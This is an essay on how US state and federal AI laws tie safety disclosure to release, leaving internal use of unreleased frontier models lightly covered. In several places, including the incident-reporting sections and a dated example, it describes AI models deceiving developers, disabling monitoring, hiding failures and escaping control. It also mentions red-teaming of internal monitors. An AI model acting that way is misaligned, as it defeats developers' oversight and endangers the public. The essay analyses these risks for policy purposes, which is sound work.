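# Internal deployment of AI models and disclosure duties that begin at release

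## How disclosure at release works, and what internal deployment is

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly require developers to publish safety information about their models. Most of these duties begin at release, when a developer makes a model available to others. But developers use new models for coding and research weeks or months before release, and they never release some of them. If a duty to publish begins at release, what must a developer disclose about a model it uses but has not released?

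California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and is in force. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. To "deploy" means, roughly, to make the model available to a third party, so a model that only its developer uses needs no transparency report. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.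 (Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage.) These developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk in general, so the public can read about a company's methods without learning that a particular model exists.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a model by adjusting its numerical parameters, called "weights", using a large body of data. Staff then test what the model can do, where it fails and which requests it refuses. The developer has deployed the model internally once employees begin to rely on it for ordinary work. Outsiders get access in stages. Evaluators, who may work for specialist organisations or government institutes, test the model for dangerous capabilities. Selected companies may get early partner access,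 which lets them use the model before general release. At general release, the model becomes available to customers or the public.

The event that makes a legal duty apply is its trigger. The table marks where the trigger for SB 53's transparency report falls.

| Stage | Who has the model, and why | Is a transparency report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's staff, to build it | No |
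| Internal testing | The developer's staff, to measure abilities and faults | No |
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and automated systems, for real work | No |
| Access for outside evaluators | Third parties, mainly to test it | No, because the statute excepts this access |
| Early partner access | Selected organisations, for testing, use or both | Depends on the primary purpose of the access |
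| General release | Customers or the public | Yes, before or at release |

Practice is less orderly than the table. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its launch, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which compiles a timeline from company documents. Outside testing of GPT-4o ran from early March to late June 2024, though the model launched on 13 May. Evaluation can start before the company's own staff make much use of a model and can continue after its public release.

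The developer Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced capabilities for cyberattack, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. On 7 April 2026, the company published a 244-page system card, a document setting out a model's capabilities and test results, although it did not intend to release the model to the public. It instead gave access to a chosen group of technology partners so that defenders could prepare before others built equivalent systems, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Detailed public information therefore arrived around the time of early partner access, when the model had been available internally since late February at the latest.

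Other gaps of this kind have been longer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. The model may have spent much of that time under test, so the figure alone does not show when employees began to depend on it. The paper also cites Meta's TestGen-LLM, a tool for generating software tests, which the company deployed only for its own Instagram and Facebook platforms.

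### What counts as internal deployment

Internal deployment is the operational use of a model inside the company that developed it. The most common definition in the literature differs slightly. Stix and colleagues describe internal deployment as making a system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording and distinguishes internal deployment from development, when engineers are still building a tool that is not yet operational. An internally deployed system already performs tasks and generates value for the company.

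That line is harder to draw in practice. If engineers use an unfinished model to write code for the next round of its own training, the model is doing useful work while still being developed. Something similar is already normal. Anthropic says Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Kwon and Casper acknowledge that one activity can be both operational use and part of development. A law that exempts research but covers deployment has to specify which category such an activity falls under.

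The word "exclusively" is a separate problem. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object that it leaves out any model that a company both sells and uses itself. They define an internally deployed model as one the developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the infrastructure that development depends on. They prefer to call models available only to their developer "unreleased".

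If internal deployment must be exclusive, a model no longer counts as internally deployed once the company starts selling it, even if staff keep giving it the same tasks with the same or wider permissions. Charnock and colleagues are right that outsiders have reason to ask about oversight of those tasks whether or not the model is on sale. But their definition excludes an unreleased model that staff use only for routine office work. The dispute over release triggers is sharpest for models that are in use inside the company and unavailable outside it.

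### How internal use differs in practice

Developers usually train the models they sell to refuse harmful requests, and add content filters and restrictions on use. Inside the company they can relax these safeguards, because the users are known employees and the safeguards often reduce what a model can do. Researchers also work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with every request, including harmful ones such as helping to plan a cyberattack. Developers keep these versions partly to measure a model's abilities without refusals getting in the way. They are unsuitable for the public, so employees with access to them have capabilities that no customer has.

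Internal systems may also have much wider access to the company itself. Kwon and Casper list permission to read proprietary code, change experimental code, launch training runs and use other internal AI systems. A customer's chatbot has no comparable access to the developer's servers. Stix and colleagues also consider a model that can alter its own weights or the training and oversight of its successors. Employees may be able to rewrite the standing instructions that govern a model's behaviour or connect it to new tools. The threats that worry critics depend heavily on such permissions, and include theft, misuse by insiders and a model that evades its developer's control.

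The same permissions make internal deployment commercially attractive. A model that can work on the company's code and run experiments on its computing clusters can help it build the next model faster. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* raises the question of why a company would sell competitors a tool that could accelerate its own research. Google already has an internal-only coding assistant. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview raised its staff's productivity fourfold on average, though this is the company's estimate of its own product.

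It is hard to establish how weak internal safeguards are in general. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues called their comparison speculative because outsiders could see so little, and they found no public evidence of what access internal systems had. Developers have disclosed more since then. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run. They also cite OpenAI's description of how it monitors internal coding agents for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct at odds with what the developer intends. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Mythos Preview for such behaviour before deploying it widely inside the company. A developer can therefore restrict a model's answers less while monitoring its behaviour more closely. However, the companies chose what to reveal in each of these cases.

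Customers, researchers, journalists and competitors can all look for faults in a released model, but people outside the company can study an unreleased one only by invitation. David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. This is evidence that an outsider can see what a capable safety team has missed, though Rein needed the company's consent to do the work.

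Internal systems also change without a release schedule. Customers want a stable version, so a developer has reason to finish, name and support one. Inside the company, engineers can retrain a model on internal code, connect it to other systems or split it into variants for different teams. Kwon and Casper point out that many small changes may add up to a substantial gain in capability, even if no single change seems to call for a new assessment.

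### Why lawmakers chose release

Disclosure duties begin at release largely because product law works that way. In the European Union, rules for toys, radio equipment, medical devices and other goods share terms that the European Commission explains in a guidance document, the Blue Guide. Cooley (2022), a law firm, describes the guide's influence as reaching beyond those goods. The central event is "placing on the market". In training slides on the guide, DG GROW (2024), the Commission's department for industry and the internal market, defines this as the first time a product becomes available on the Union market. Each individual product can be placed on the market only once.

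The trade association EDANA (2026) explains in guidance to its members that making a product available in this sense requires an offer or agreement between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in the product, whether for money or free of charge. A manufacturer that keeps a machine for its own workshop has made no such transfer. For most goods this is a sensible point for rules to begin, since a toy still in the factory endangers few people and its design is settled by the time it reaches a shop.

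California's AI rules also tie disclosure to release. An earlier duty, described in the digest of SB 53 at CalMatters, requires developers to post documentation about training data before they make a generative AI system publicly available to Californians. SB 53's transparency report must give the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. Some of these entries make little sense for a model with no release date and no customers.

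The state's preparatory work makes the link to consumer products explicit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) drew lessons on transparency from consumer products and the energy industry, and recommended incident reporting to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts". The legislature's findings in SB 53 repeat that idea in almost the same words. The report also named testing before deployment as an area where the public lacks information, so its concern was not limited to products on sale.

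Release is also a practical trigger because it happens publicly on a known date, so anyone can check whether the developer had posted its report by then. Internal use may have no such date. Kwon and Casper describe a model that moves gradually from experiment to daily reliance, gaining users and permissions each month, and ask when a duty triggered by "deployment" would apply. The difficulty is real but may be smaller than they suggest. Anthropic ran its 24-hour test before a recognisable step, opening Mythos Preview to wide internal use. A company that can schedule a test before that step can also date it, though a regulator has no way to observe the date independently.

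In other regulated industries, disclosure can begin long before a product goes on sale. Kwon and Casper give the example of medicines, where American companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. They say AI laws tie disclosure to release because of assumptions that development ends before deployment starts and that risk comes from external use. Neither assumption holds well where a company's unreleased models already write its code and help train their successors.

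Three positions have emerged on what developers should disclose and when. The first is that they should publish at release, when people outside the company are first exposed to the model and its existence is no longer a commercial secret. The second is that they should report internal use to the government in confidence. SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to do this, in addition to publishing a report at release. The third is that they should publish before release. Charnock and colleagues propose a high-level public report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly.

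## How California, New York, Illinois and a federal bill define deployment

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a report when it "deploys" a model, so the definition of that word determines which models need a report. Section 22757.11(e) defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving a third party access primarily so that it can develop or evaluate the model does not count, and neither does use by the developer's own staff, however extensive.

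Other provisions confirm this reading. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and listing use separately would be odd if it were a kind of deployment. The rules on safety frameworks also distinguish deploying a model from using it inside the company, and the legislature set separate duties for internal use.

The act does not define "third party", so if one company in a corporate group trains a model and a sister company uses it, it is unclear whether the sister company counts as a third party or as part of the developer. The act defines "affiliate", but uses the term only to add up revenue.

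A model can also affect the public without being available to anyone. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's announcement that Grok, made by his company xAI, would read every post on his social network to match users with content. Grok meets the definition because it is on general release. But a company could use an unreleased model only to rank posts. Millions of people would see the results without being able to use, modify or copy the model, so on the natural reading its developer would not have deployed it.

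### When the transparency report is due, and from whom

Section 22757.12(c) requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Retraining alone does not trigger this duty. Even if engineers changed an internal model every week from January to August, the first report would be due only when a third party got access to some version of it. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides that a change is substantial, but that decision affects reporting only for models it deploys.

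The duties also depend on the developer's size. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework and send summaries about internal use to the state.

The $500 million revenue threshold spares small companies, as the legislature intended, but it could also spare a well-funded company that releases none of its models. Such a company may sell very little, so it could live on investors' money, train a frontier model and use it internally for years without sending the state any summaries. Developers that already earn billions from their models are above the threshold.

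### What the framework must cover

A large frontier developer has to write, publish and comply with its frontier AI framework. Section 22757.12(a) lists ten subjects for it, three of which bear directly on models that nobody outside the company has. The framework must describe how the company:

- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally";
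- protects the weights of unreleased models against theft and tampering;
- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The act does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper count this among the ambiguities in California's and New York's laws that could let internal systems escape oversight. A company might measure the extent of use by how many employees use the model, how many tasks it performs, how much computing power it uses or what permissions it holds, and the results can differ. Five engineers who let a model launch training runs are few in number, but their use may carry more risk than that of a thousand colleagues who have it draft emails.

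The missing definition has a limited effect because "extensively" qualifies only the review of safeguards. It does not qualify the item on managing risk from internal use or the duty to send summaries to the state. A company that considers its use of a model modest must still explain how it manages the risk and report any assessment it makes. But it can avoid reviewing its safeguards when it decides to use the model, and that review is the closest thing in SB 53 to a check before internal use begins. Anthropic did this kind of check when it tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before opening the model to wide internal use.

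The act sets no standard that a framework must meet, so how demanding the review is depends on the company. But the act does make the company's own commitments binding. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, a large developer that fails to follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. This gives companies some reason to promise little, because a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

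### What the internal-use summary covers

Under section 22757.12(d), a large developer must summarise for the Office of Emergency Services "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models inside the company. This duty applies only if the developer has made such an assessment.

The framework partly closes this gap. A company that promises to assess every model before wide internal use, and then doesn't, breaches its framework and risks a penalty. But if a company promises one assessment a year, it could start using several new models between assessments without a breach, and the state would receive nothing about them in the meantime.

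A developer can also replace the quarterly deadline with "another reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing, and it does not need the office's approval. If a developer reported only once a year, the Attorney General could argue in court that the schedule was unreasonable, but the act gives no test of reasonableness.

The act also lists the required contents of transparency reports item by item, but is much less specific about these summaries. Section 22757.12(d) does not require a company to name the model, say when staff began using it or list its permissions. A summary could cover several models together. The office must keep the summaries confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them across companies.

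By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". No agency has to make a yearly recommendation about "deploy", the term that triggers the disclosure duties, though legislators can still amend its definition at any time.

### Which incidents a developer must report

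The duty to report critical safety incidents applies to any frontier model, whether or not it has been deployed, and the report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. A developer must inform the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

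Section 22757.11(d) recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

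Under SB 53, only a model's deception of its developer can be reportable before any harm has occurred. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model, the law would not require a report unless the theft led to death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also would not require one if an internal coding agent broke out of its test environment and into another company's servers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, unless the damage was catastrophic. The incidents of 2026 made such cases a practical concern.

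The deception clause is broader, but it requires judgement. A model that deletes a log to hide a failed task has deceived its developer. Because the developer holds the evidence, it must make the first decision on whether the model has also shown "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company that reads the clause narrowly may conclude in good faith that it has nothing to report.

The act also protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has released the model. The whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of weights that causes only property loss. Such a theft can therefore be a critical safety incident under that chapter without being one that the company must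 report.

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the civil penalty for failing to do so applies only to large frontier developers.

### How publication became a confidential filing

Earlier California bills went further on internal use. Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited "releasing or using" models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. That description comes from the synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July 2025 hearing. A longer passage in the analysis mentions only a ban on release, so the synopsis is a better guide to the bill's general reach than to its exact terms.

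Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the parts of his message that the committee reproduces, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not criticise the restriction on use in those parts.

SB 53 was Wiener's narrower second attempt, built around disclosure. The text of 8 July 2025 already defined "deploy" by reference to third parties, with the same exception for developing and evaluating the model. It separately required large developers to publish on their websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, following a schedule in days that they set themselves. They could redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if they described and justified the redactions.

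The committee supported this duty because the most serious risks "may emerge well before deployment". It argued that publication would help experts, decision-makers and the public prepare. It also quoted an observation in the state's expert report on frontier AI that rules on internal deployment are common for high-risk emerging technologies.

In July, Wiener accepted a further amendment that would have required a developer to inform the Attorney General when one of its models first crossed certain capability thresholds the developer had set, whether or not the model had been released. Under the enacted law, large developers must describe their thresholds in the framework and summarise their risk assessments when they deploy a model, but they do not have to report to anyone merely because a model crosses a threshold inside the company.

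By September, amendments had removed internal-use risk assessments from public disclosure. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lists this among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The July text had required developers to publish the assessments themselves, subject to redaction. Under the amended bill, developers would instead send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which would keep them confidential.

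The same amendments narrowed the definition of an incident. In July, before the amendments, any unauthorised access to a model's weights was reportable, as was a loss of control that damaged property, and deception counted without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. Two of the changes expanded the coverage of internal use, or at least preserved some of it. Incident reports now had to state whether internal use was involved, and the framework had to cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company.

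The committee kept almost all of its argument for disclosure after the change. In its September analysis, it repeated that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, and added that transparency reports cover only models that developers have released. But it now promised "some insight and scrutiny", whereas in July it had said the bill would give "insight and scrutiny" from training onwards. The committee did not explain why the public no longer needed information that the committee had considered useful in July.

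There was little time to debate the amendments to SB 53. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025) lists amended texts dated 2 and 5 September. At the hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained that the bill had returned to committee because members had substantially amended it on the Assembly floor. She allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each. The committee's analysis warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

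The committee did not identify which opponents had asked for confidentiality. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill at that stage, while Anthropic supported it. California's constitution requires legislators to justify limits on public access to government records, so section 6 of the act gives an official reason. The legislature found that disclosing these assessments could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a weaker reason for withholding entire assessments than for withholding sensitive details, because the July text already allowed developers to redact such details before publishing.

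### New York's two definitions, and Illinois

New York's legislature initially counted a developer's own use of a frontier model as deployment, with some exceptions. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, defined deploying as "to use a frontier model" or to make it foreseeably available to third parties (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). The definition did not cover training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, or complying with the law.

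As a result, before its staff could put a model to ordinary use, a large developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. It also had to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant roughly a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. If the risk remained unreasonable, the developer could not deploy the model, even for ordinary work inside the company.

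The exceptions would have been hard to apply to AI research. They covered evaluation of "other frontier models", but training and development of only "the frontier model". Under a literal reading, engineers could have used a model while developing that same model, or to test another, without deploying it, but using it to write code for its successor would have counted as deployment. A developer would surely have argued for a broader reading, because companies use each model to help build the next and the work is difficult to divide.

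Despite its early trigger, the June text would not have guaranteed the public new information about each model. It required developers to publish a protocol describing their methods, but not a transparency report on each model. A company that already had a suitable protocol might have had nothing new to publish when staff started using its next model. Developers had to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them, but did not have to publish the records.

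None of this survived in the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and adopts California's definition of "deploy" almost word for word. It also adopts California's four kinds of critical safety incident, its transparency report and the phrase "extensively internally", which neither law defines.

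New York nevertheless gives its regulator a stronger position on internal use. A large developer must send its internal-use summaries every three months unless a new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees to a different schedule. The office can share the summaries with other government bodies. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it has occurred.

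Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, so the requirement applies even to companies that have released nothing. The statement must identify the company, its main owners and its contacts, but need not list its models. The office can require further information and may be able to use that power to ask what a company is running internally. Pozza, Scott and White note that the office can also make rules under the act.

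From 2028, the office must publish an annual report that includes any updates it recommends to the law. Unlike California's review, this report could cover the meaning of "deploy".

New York's law applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. This limit matters more for unreleased models, because a model on general release will almost certainly have some customers in New York. An internal model is covered only if the company develops or runs it at least partly there, so a developer whose staff and computers were all in California could keep one outside the law until release.

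New York's law also appears to contain a drafting error. Its exemption from public-records requests covers internal-use assessments reported under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. The corresponding reference in California's act is correct. A court would probably read the New York provision as the legislature evidently meant it, since the law elsewhere requires a confidential channel for these summaries.

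Illinois's governor signed that state's statute, SB 315, in July 2026. A developer subject to it has to check how it defines deployment and whether it places separate duties on internal use. New York's change of course shows that duties under state laws on the same subject may not be triggered by the same event.

### The federal proposal

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill would define deployment as giving access to an advanced AI system outside its developer's custody, so use by the developer's own staff would not count. However, the bill's duties to provide information would cover all developers of such systems, including those that had not deployed any.

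Kwon and Casper report that officials could request code, data and model weights, whereas California's SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, not the evaluation data behind them. But officials would have to know which company to ask, and a system used only internally gives no outward sign that it exists. New York's disclosure statement at least identifies the developers.

Kwon and Casper also find that enforcement would apply only when a company released a system externally. If so, a developer that kept its system in-house would have to provide information on request but would face no penalty for refusing. A company planning to sell its model later would have more reason to cooperate, since it would eventually need to comply, so enforcement would be weakest for systems that a company never intends to release.

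This fits poorly with the dangers the bill is meant to address. Its evaluations would test for "scheming behavior", in which a system covertly pursues its own aims, and for loss of human control. Either could arise while a model is working on its developer's code, long before customers have access.

### A dated example

Suppose a large frontier developer starts using a new model internally on 1 February 2027. It gives outside evaluators access on 1 April, opens the model to twenty partner firms on 1 June and releases it to the public on 1 September.

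Under SB 53, internal use in February requires no transparency report. Neither does the evaluators' access in April, because its primary purpose is evaluation. Whether the partners' access in June requires one depends on why they have the model. If their access counts as deployment, the report is due by 1 June, 120 days after internal use began; otherwise it is due by 1 September, after 212 days.

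The amended RAISE Act will be in force by then and gives the same two dates if the model falls within New York's territorial limit. The earlier drafts would have produced different results. The table's result for the July 2025 text of SB 53 is based on the assumption that the developer completed a risk assessment of internal use on 1 February and had given itself 90 days to publish it.

| Text | First public document due | Deadline | Days after internal use began |
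|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE, June 2025 | Safety and security protocol, if not already published | Before 1 February | 0 |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Assessment of risk from internal use, with redactions | 2 May | 90 |
| SB 53 as enacted, if partner access counts | Transparency report | 1 June | 120 |
| SB 53 as enacted, if partner access does not count | Transparency report | 1 September | 212 |

These documents differ in content as well as timing. The protocol would describe the company's general precautions, the July assessment would cover the risks of internal use, and a transparency report covers the model as the company offers it to others.

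The state could get some information before the public does. If the developer sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, the one covering the February assessment would reach the Office of Emergency Services by 31 March, 58 days after internal use began. If a half-yearly schedule counted as reasonable, the summary would arrive on 30 June, four weeks after the partner firms got the model.

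An incident could bring the date forward. If the developer discovers on 10 March that the model has been disabling its monitoring and concealing the fact, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, it must report this to California by 25 March. New York's 72-hour limit would expire on 13 March if the developer recognised the incident immediately. Neither law would require the developer to tell the public at that point.

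If partner access counted as deployment and the developer substantially modified the model over the summer, it would owe a second transparency report at release. The developer would never owe any transparency report if partner access did not count and it decided in August to keep the model for itself.

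## When early access for partners counts as deployment

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new model, which it defines as making the model available to "a third party". The definition sets no minimum number of recipients and does not require payment or an announcement, so giving a new model to one outside company can trigger the report even without a public launch.

A limited preview can therefore trigger a report, which is due before or when the first partner gets access. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the developer can include the required information in a system card instead of writing a separate document. The developer may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Opening the preview to more partners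 later does not require another report, because the duty applies only to a new model or a substantially modified version.

### What the exception covers

Access does not count as deployment if the developer gives it "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This exception is practical because a large developer's report must cover outside evaluators' work. If their access counted as deployment, the report would be due before they had started.

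The act does not define "primary purpose". Access often has several purposes, and the developer's may differ from the recipient's. The wording links the purpose to making the model available, which suggests that the developer's reason matters most. But if the developer's own account were decisive, it could avoid the report by calling every preview a test. A court would probably also consider the terms of access and what the recipient did with the model.

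The act does not limit "evaluating" to safety testing, so the word might cover a bank that tries a model before deciding whether to buy it. But the words "the frontier model" require the development or evaluation to concern the model that the developer has made available, so using that model to test a different one falls outside the exception.

The July 2025 draft of the bill would have made the exception easier to check. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it also required the transparency report to state the time and extent of outside assessors' access before deployment, whether those assessors were independent, and what limits the developer had placed on the assessment or on what the assessors could reveal. The enacted law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer can therefore comply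 without revealing when anyone outside the company first got the model, although outsiders need that date to judge whether the report was on time.

### Four cases

Suppose a developer pays a specialist firm to spend three weeks testing whether a new model will help plan a biological attack. The firm is a third party that uses the model, but the primary purpose is evaluation, so no report is due. The firm does not have to be independent or unpaid for the exception to apply. The exception also covers contractors who rate a model's answers so that the developer can train it further, since their work is part of developing the model. It would no longer apply if the developer let the testing firm keep the model afterwards to write its own software.

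Whether early access counts as deployment is less certain when a partner reports bugs while using the model for its own work. For example, a software company's 300 engineers might write code with an unreleased model and send the developer a list of faults each week. The developer may have arranged the preview mainly to get that list, while the engineers spend nearly all their time on their own products. The developer can argue that the access is for evaluation if only its own aim counts, but the model has been deployed if the recipient's main activity counts.

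The second reading is more persuasive in this example. Customers report bugs in almost all software, including software on general release, so if feedback alone made use count as evaluation, almost no use would count as deployment. The developer's case would be stronger if the contract set particular tests, kept the model out of the partner's live products and ended access when the tests were finished. Payment by volume and freedom to use the model for any purpose would weaken it.

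A customer preview under a confidentiality agreement can still count as deployment, since the definition does not require the access to be public. A developer that wants to show a model secretly to one important customer may therefore have to publish a report first. It could redact some of the contents, but publishing the report would make it hard to keep the new model's existence secret.

The developer might reply that the customer is evaluating the model to decide whether to buy it. Read literally, the exception could cover a short trial of that kind. But the act pairs "evaluating" with "developing", which suggests work that helps the developer build or assess the model, rather than a buyer's comparison of products. The wording does not settle which reading is right, but once the customer relies on the model for live work, it is much harder to argue that the customer is mainly evaluating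 it, even if both sides still call the arrangement a trial.

The fourth case is an affiliate, which the act defines as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under common control with it. The act uses the term only for adding up revenue, and not in its definition of "deploy". This suggests that legislators mentioned affiliates where they wanted to treat a group as one company, so an affiliate may count as a third party under that definition. But "third party" ordinarily means an outsider, and many people would call a parent company's use of its subsidiary's model internal.

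Whether a related company counts as a third party matters when a group keeps its research laboratory and product business in separate companies. If the product company is a third party, the laboratory must publish a transparency report before or when that company's staff start using the model for ordinary work. If it is not, their use is internal and requires no report. In either case, the laboratory can share the model without publishing anything if the product company's main task is to help develop or evaluate it.

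### What developers did in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), so it was in force when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave selected organisations access to the three models below. Developers were already publishing system cards and model cards before that date, so publishing one does not show that a company thought the law required it.

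| Model | Outside users | Access in 2026 | Public card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Many of the initial partners | Several weeks before 7 April | Not yet published |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 initial partners in total | Announced 7 April | Published the same day |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 further organisations | Expansion announced 2 June | Published eight weeks earlier |
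| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations | From 3 September | Published the same day |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Selected cybersecurity partners | Announced 30 September | Updated 13 October; date of first version unclear |

Anthropic announced access to Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and said that more than 40 other organisations also had access. Many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks", so they had access before Anthropic published the model's system card. Anthropic had opened an early version to its own staff on 24 February, according to the *System Card* (2026). The partners' access probably began in the six weeks between then and the announcement, but Anthropic gave no exact date.

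From 7 April, the stated purpose of the partners' access was defensive security work. Partners were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and the terms restricted them to cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay for the model. It had separately given the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to evaluate its risks. The partners' access is therefore hard to describe as primarily evaluation, although Anthropic expected to learn from their work. In a risk update that accompanied the system card, Anthropic described the recipients as "certain customers in a limited-release research preview", which combines the language of a commercial service with that of a test.

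The purpose of the earlier access is less clear. If those partners were mainly testing the model, a report on 7 April was early enough. If they were mainly securing their own software, they were using a deployed model, and SB 53 required a report when they got access. Anthropic did not discuss this in its announcement. It said it published a card because it considered it important to document the model and learn about it, even without general access.

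By June, partners were using the model for their own work. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and that many now used the model to write patches and check software before release. In June it added roughly 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. The card was already public, so these new partners could have read it before they got access.

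OpenAI disclosed some information about GPT-6 Astra before any announced outside use. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its risk framework. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level, gave some test results and promised a system card at launch. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the first users that day were a limited set of organisations in the company's Daybreak Access programme, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to follow within days.

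Some outside companies may have had Astra earlier. The security firm Gray Swan worked with OpenAI to test whether malicious instructions hidden in documents could mislead the model. The card includes such tests, which fit the exception well. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is a less certain example. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business customers, quotes a Cognition executive on integrating Astra into Devin on launch day and on the model's results in Cognition's own tests. This suggests that Cognition had access before launch, but OpenAI does not say when that access began.

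If Cognition did have the model early, running tests on it could count as evaluation. Preparing it for Devin looks more like "combination with other software", which is one of the four kinds of availability in the definition of deployment. Whether the exception applies would then depend on which activity was the primary purpose. The same problem arises with Astra, because OpenAI planned to give its advanced cybersecurity capabilities first to a "small group of alpha testers". The word "testers" leaves unclear whether they were mainly studying the model or using it to find flaws in other software.

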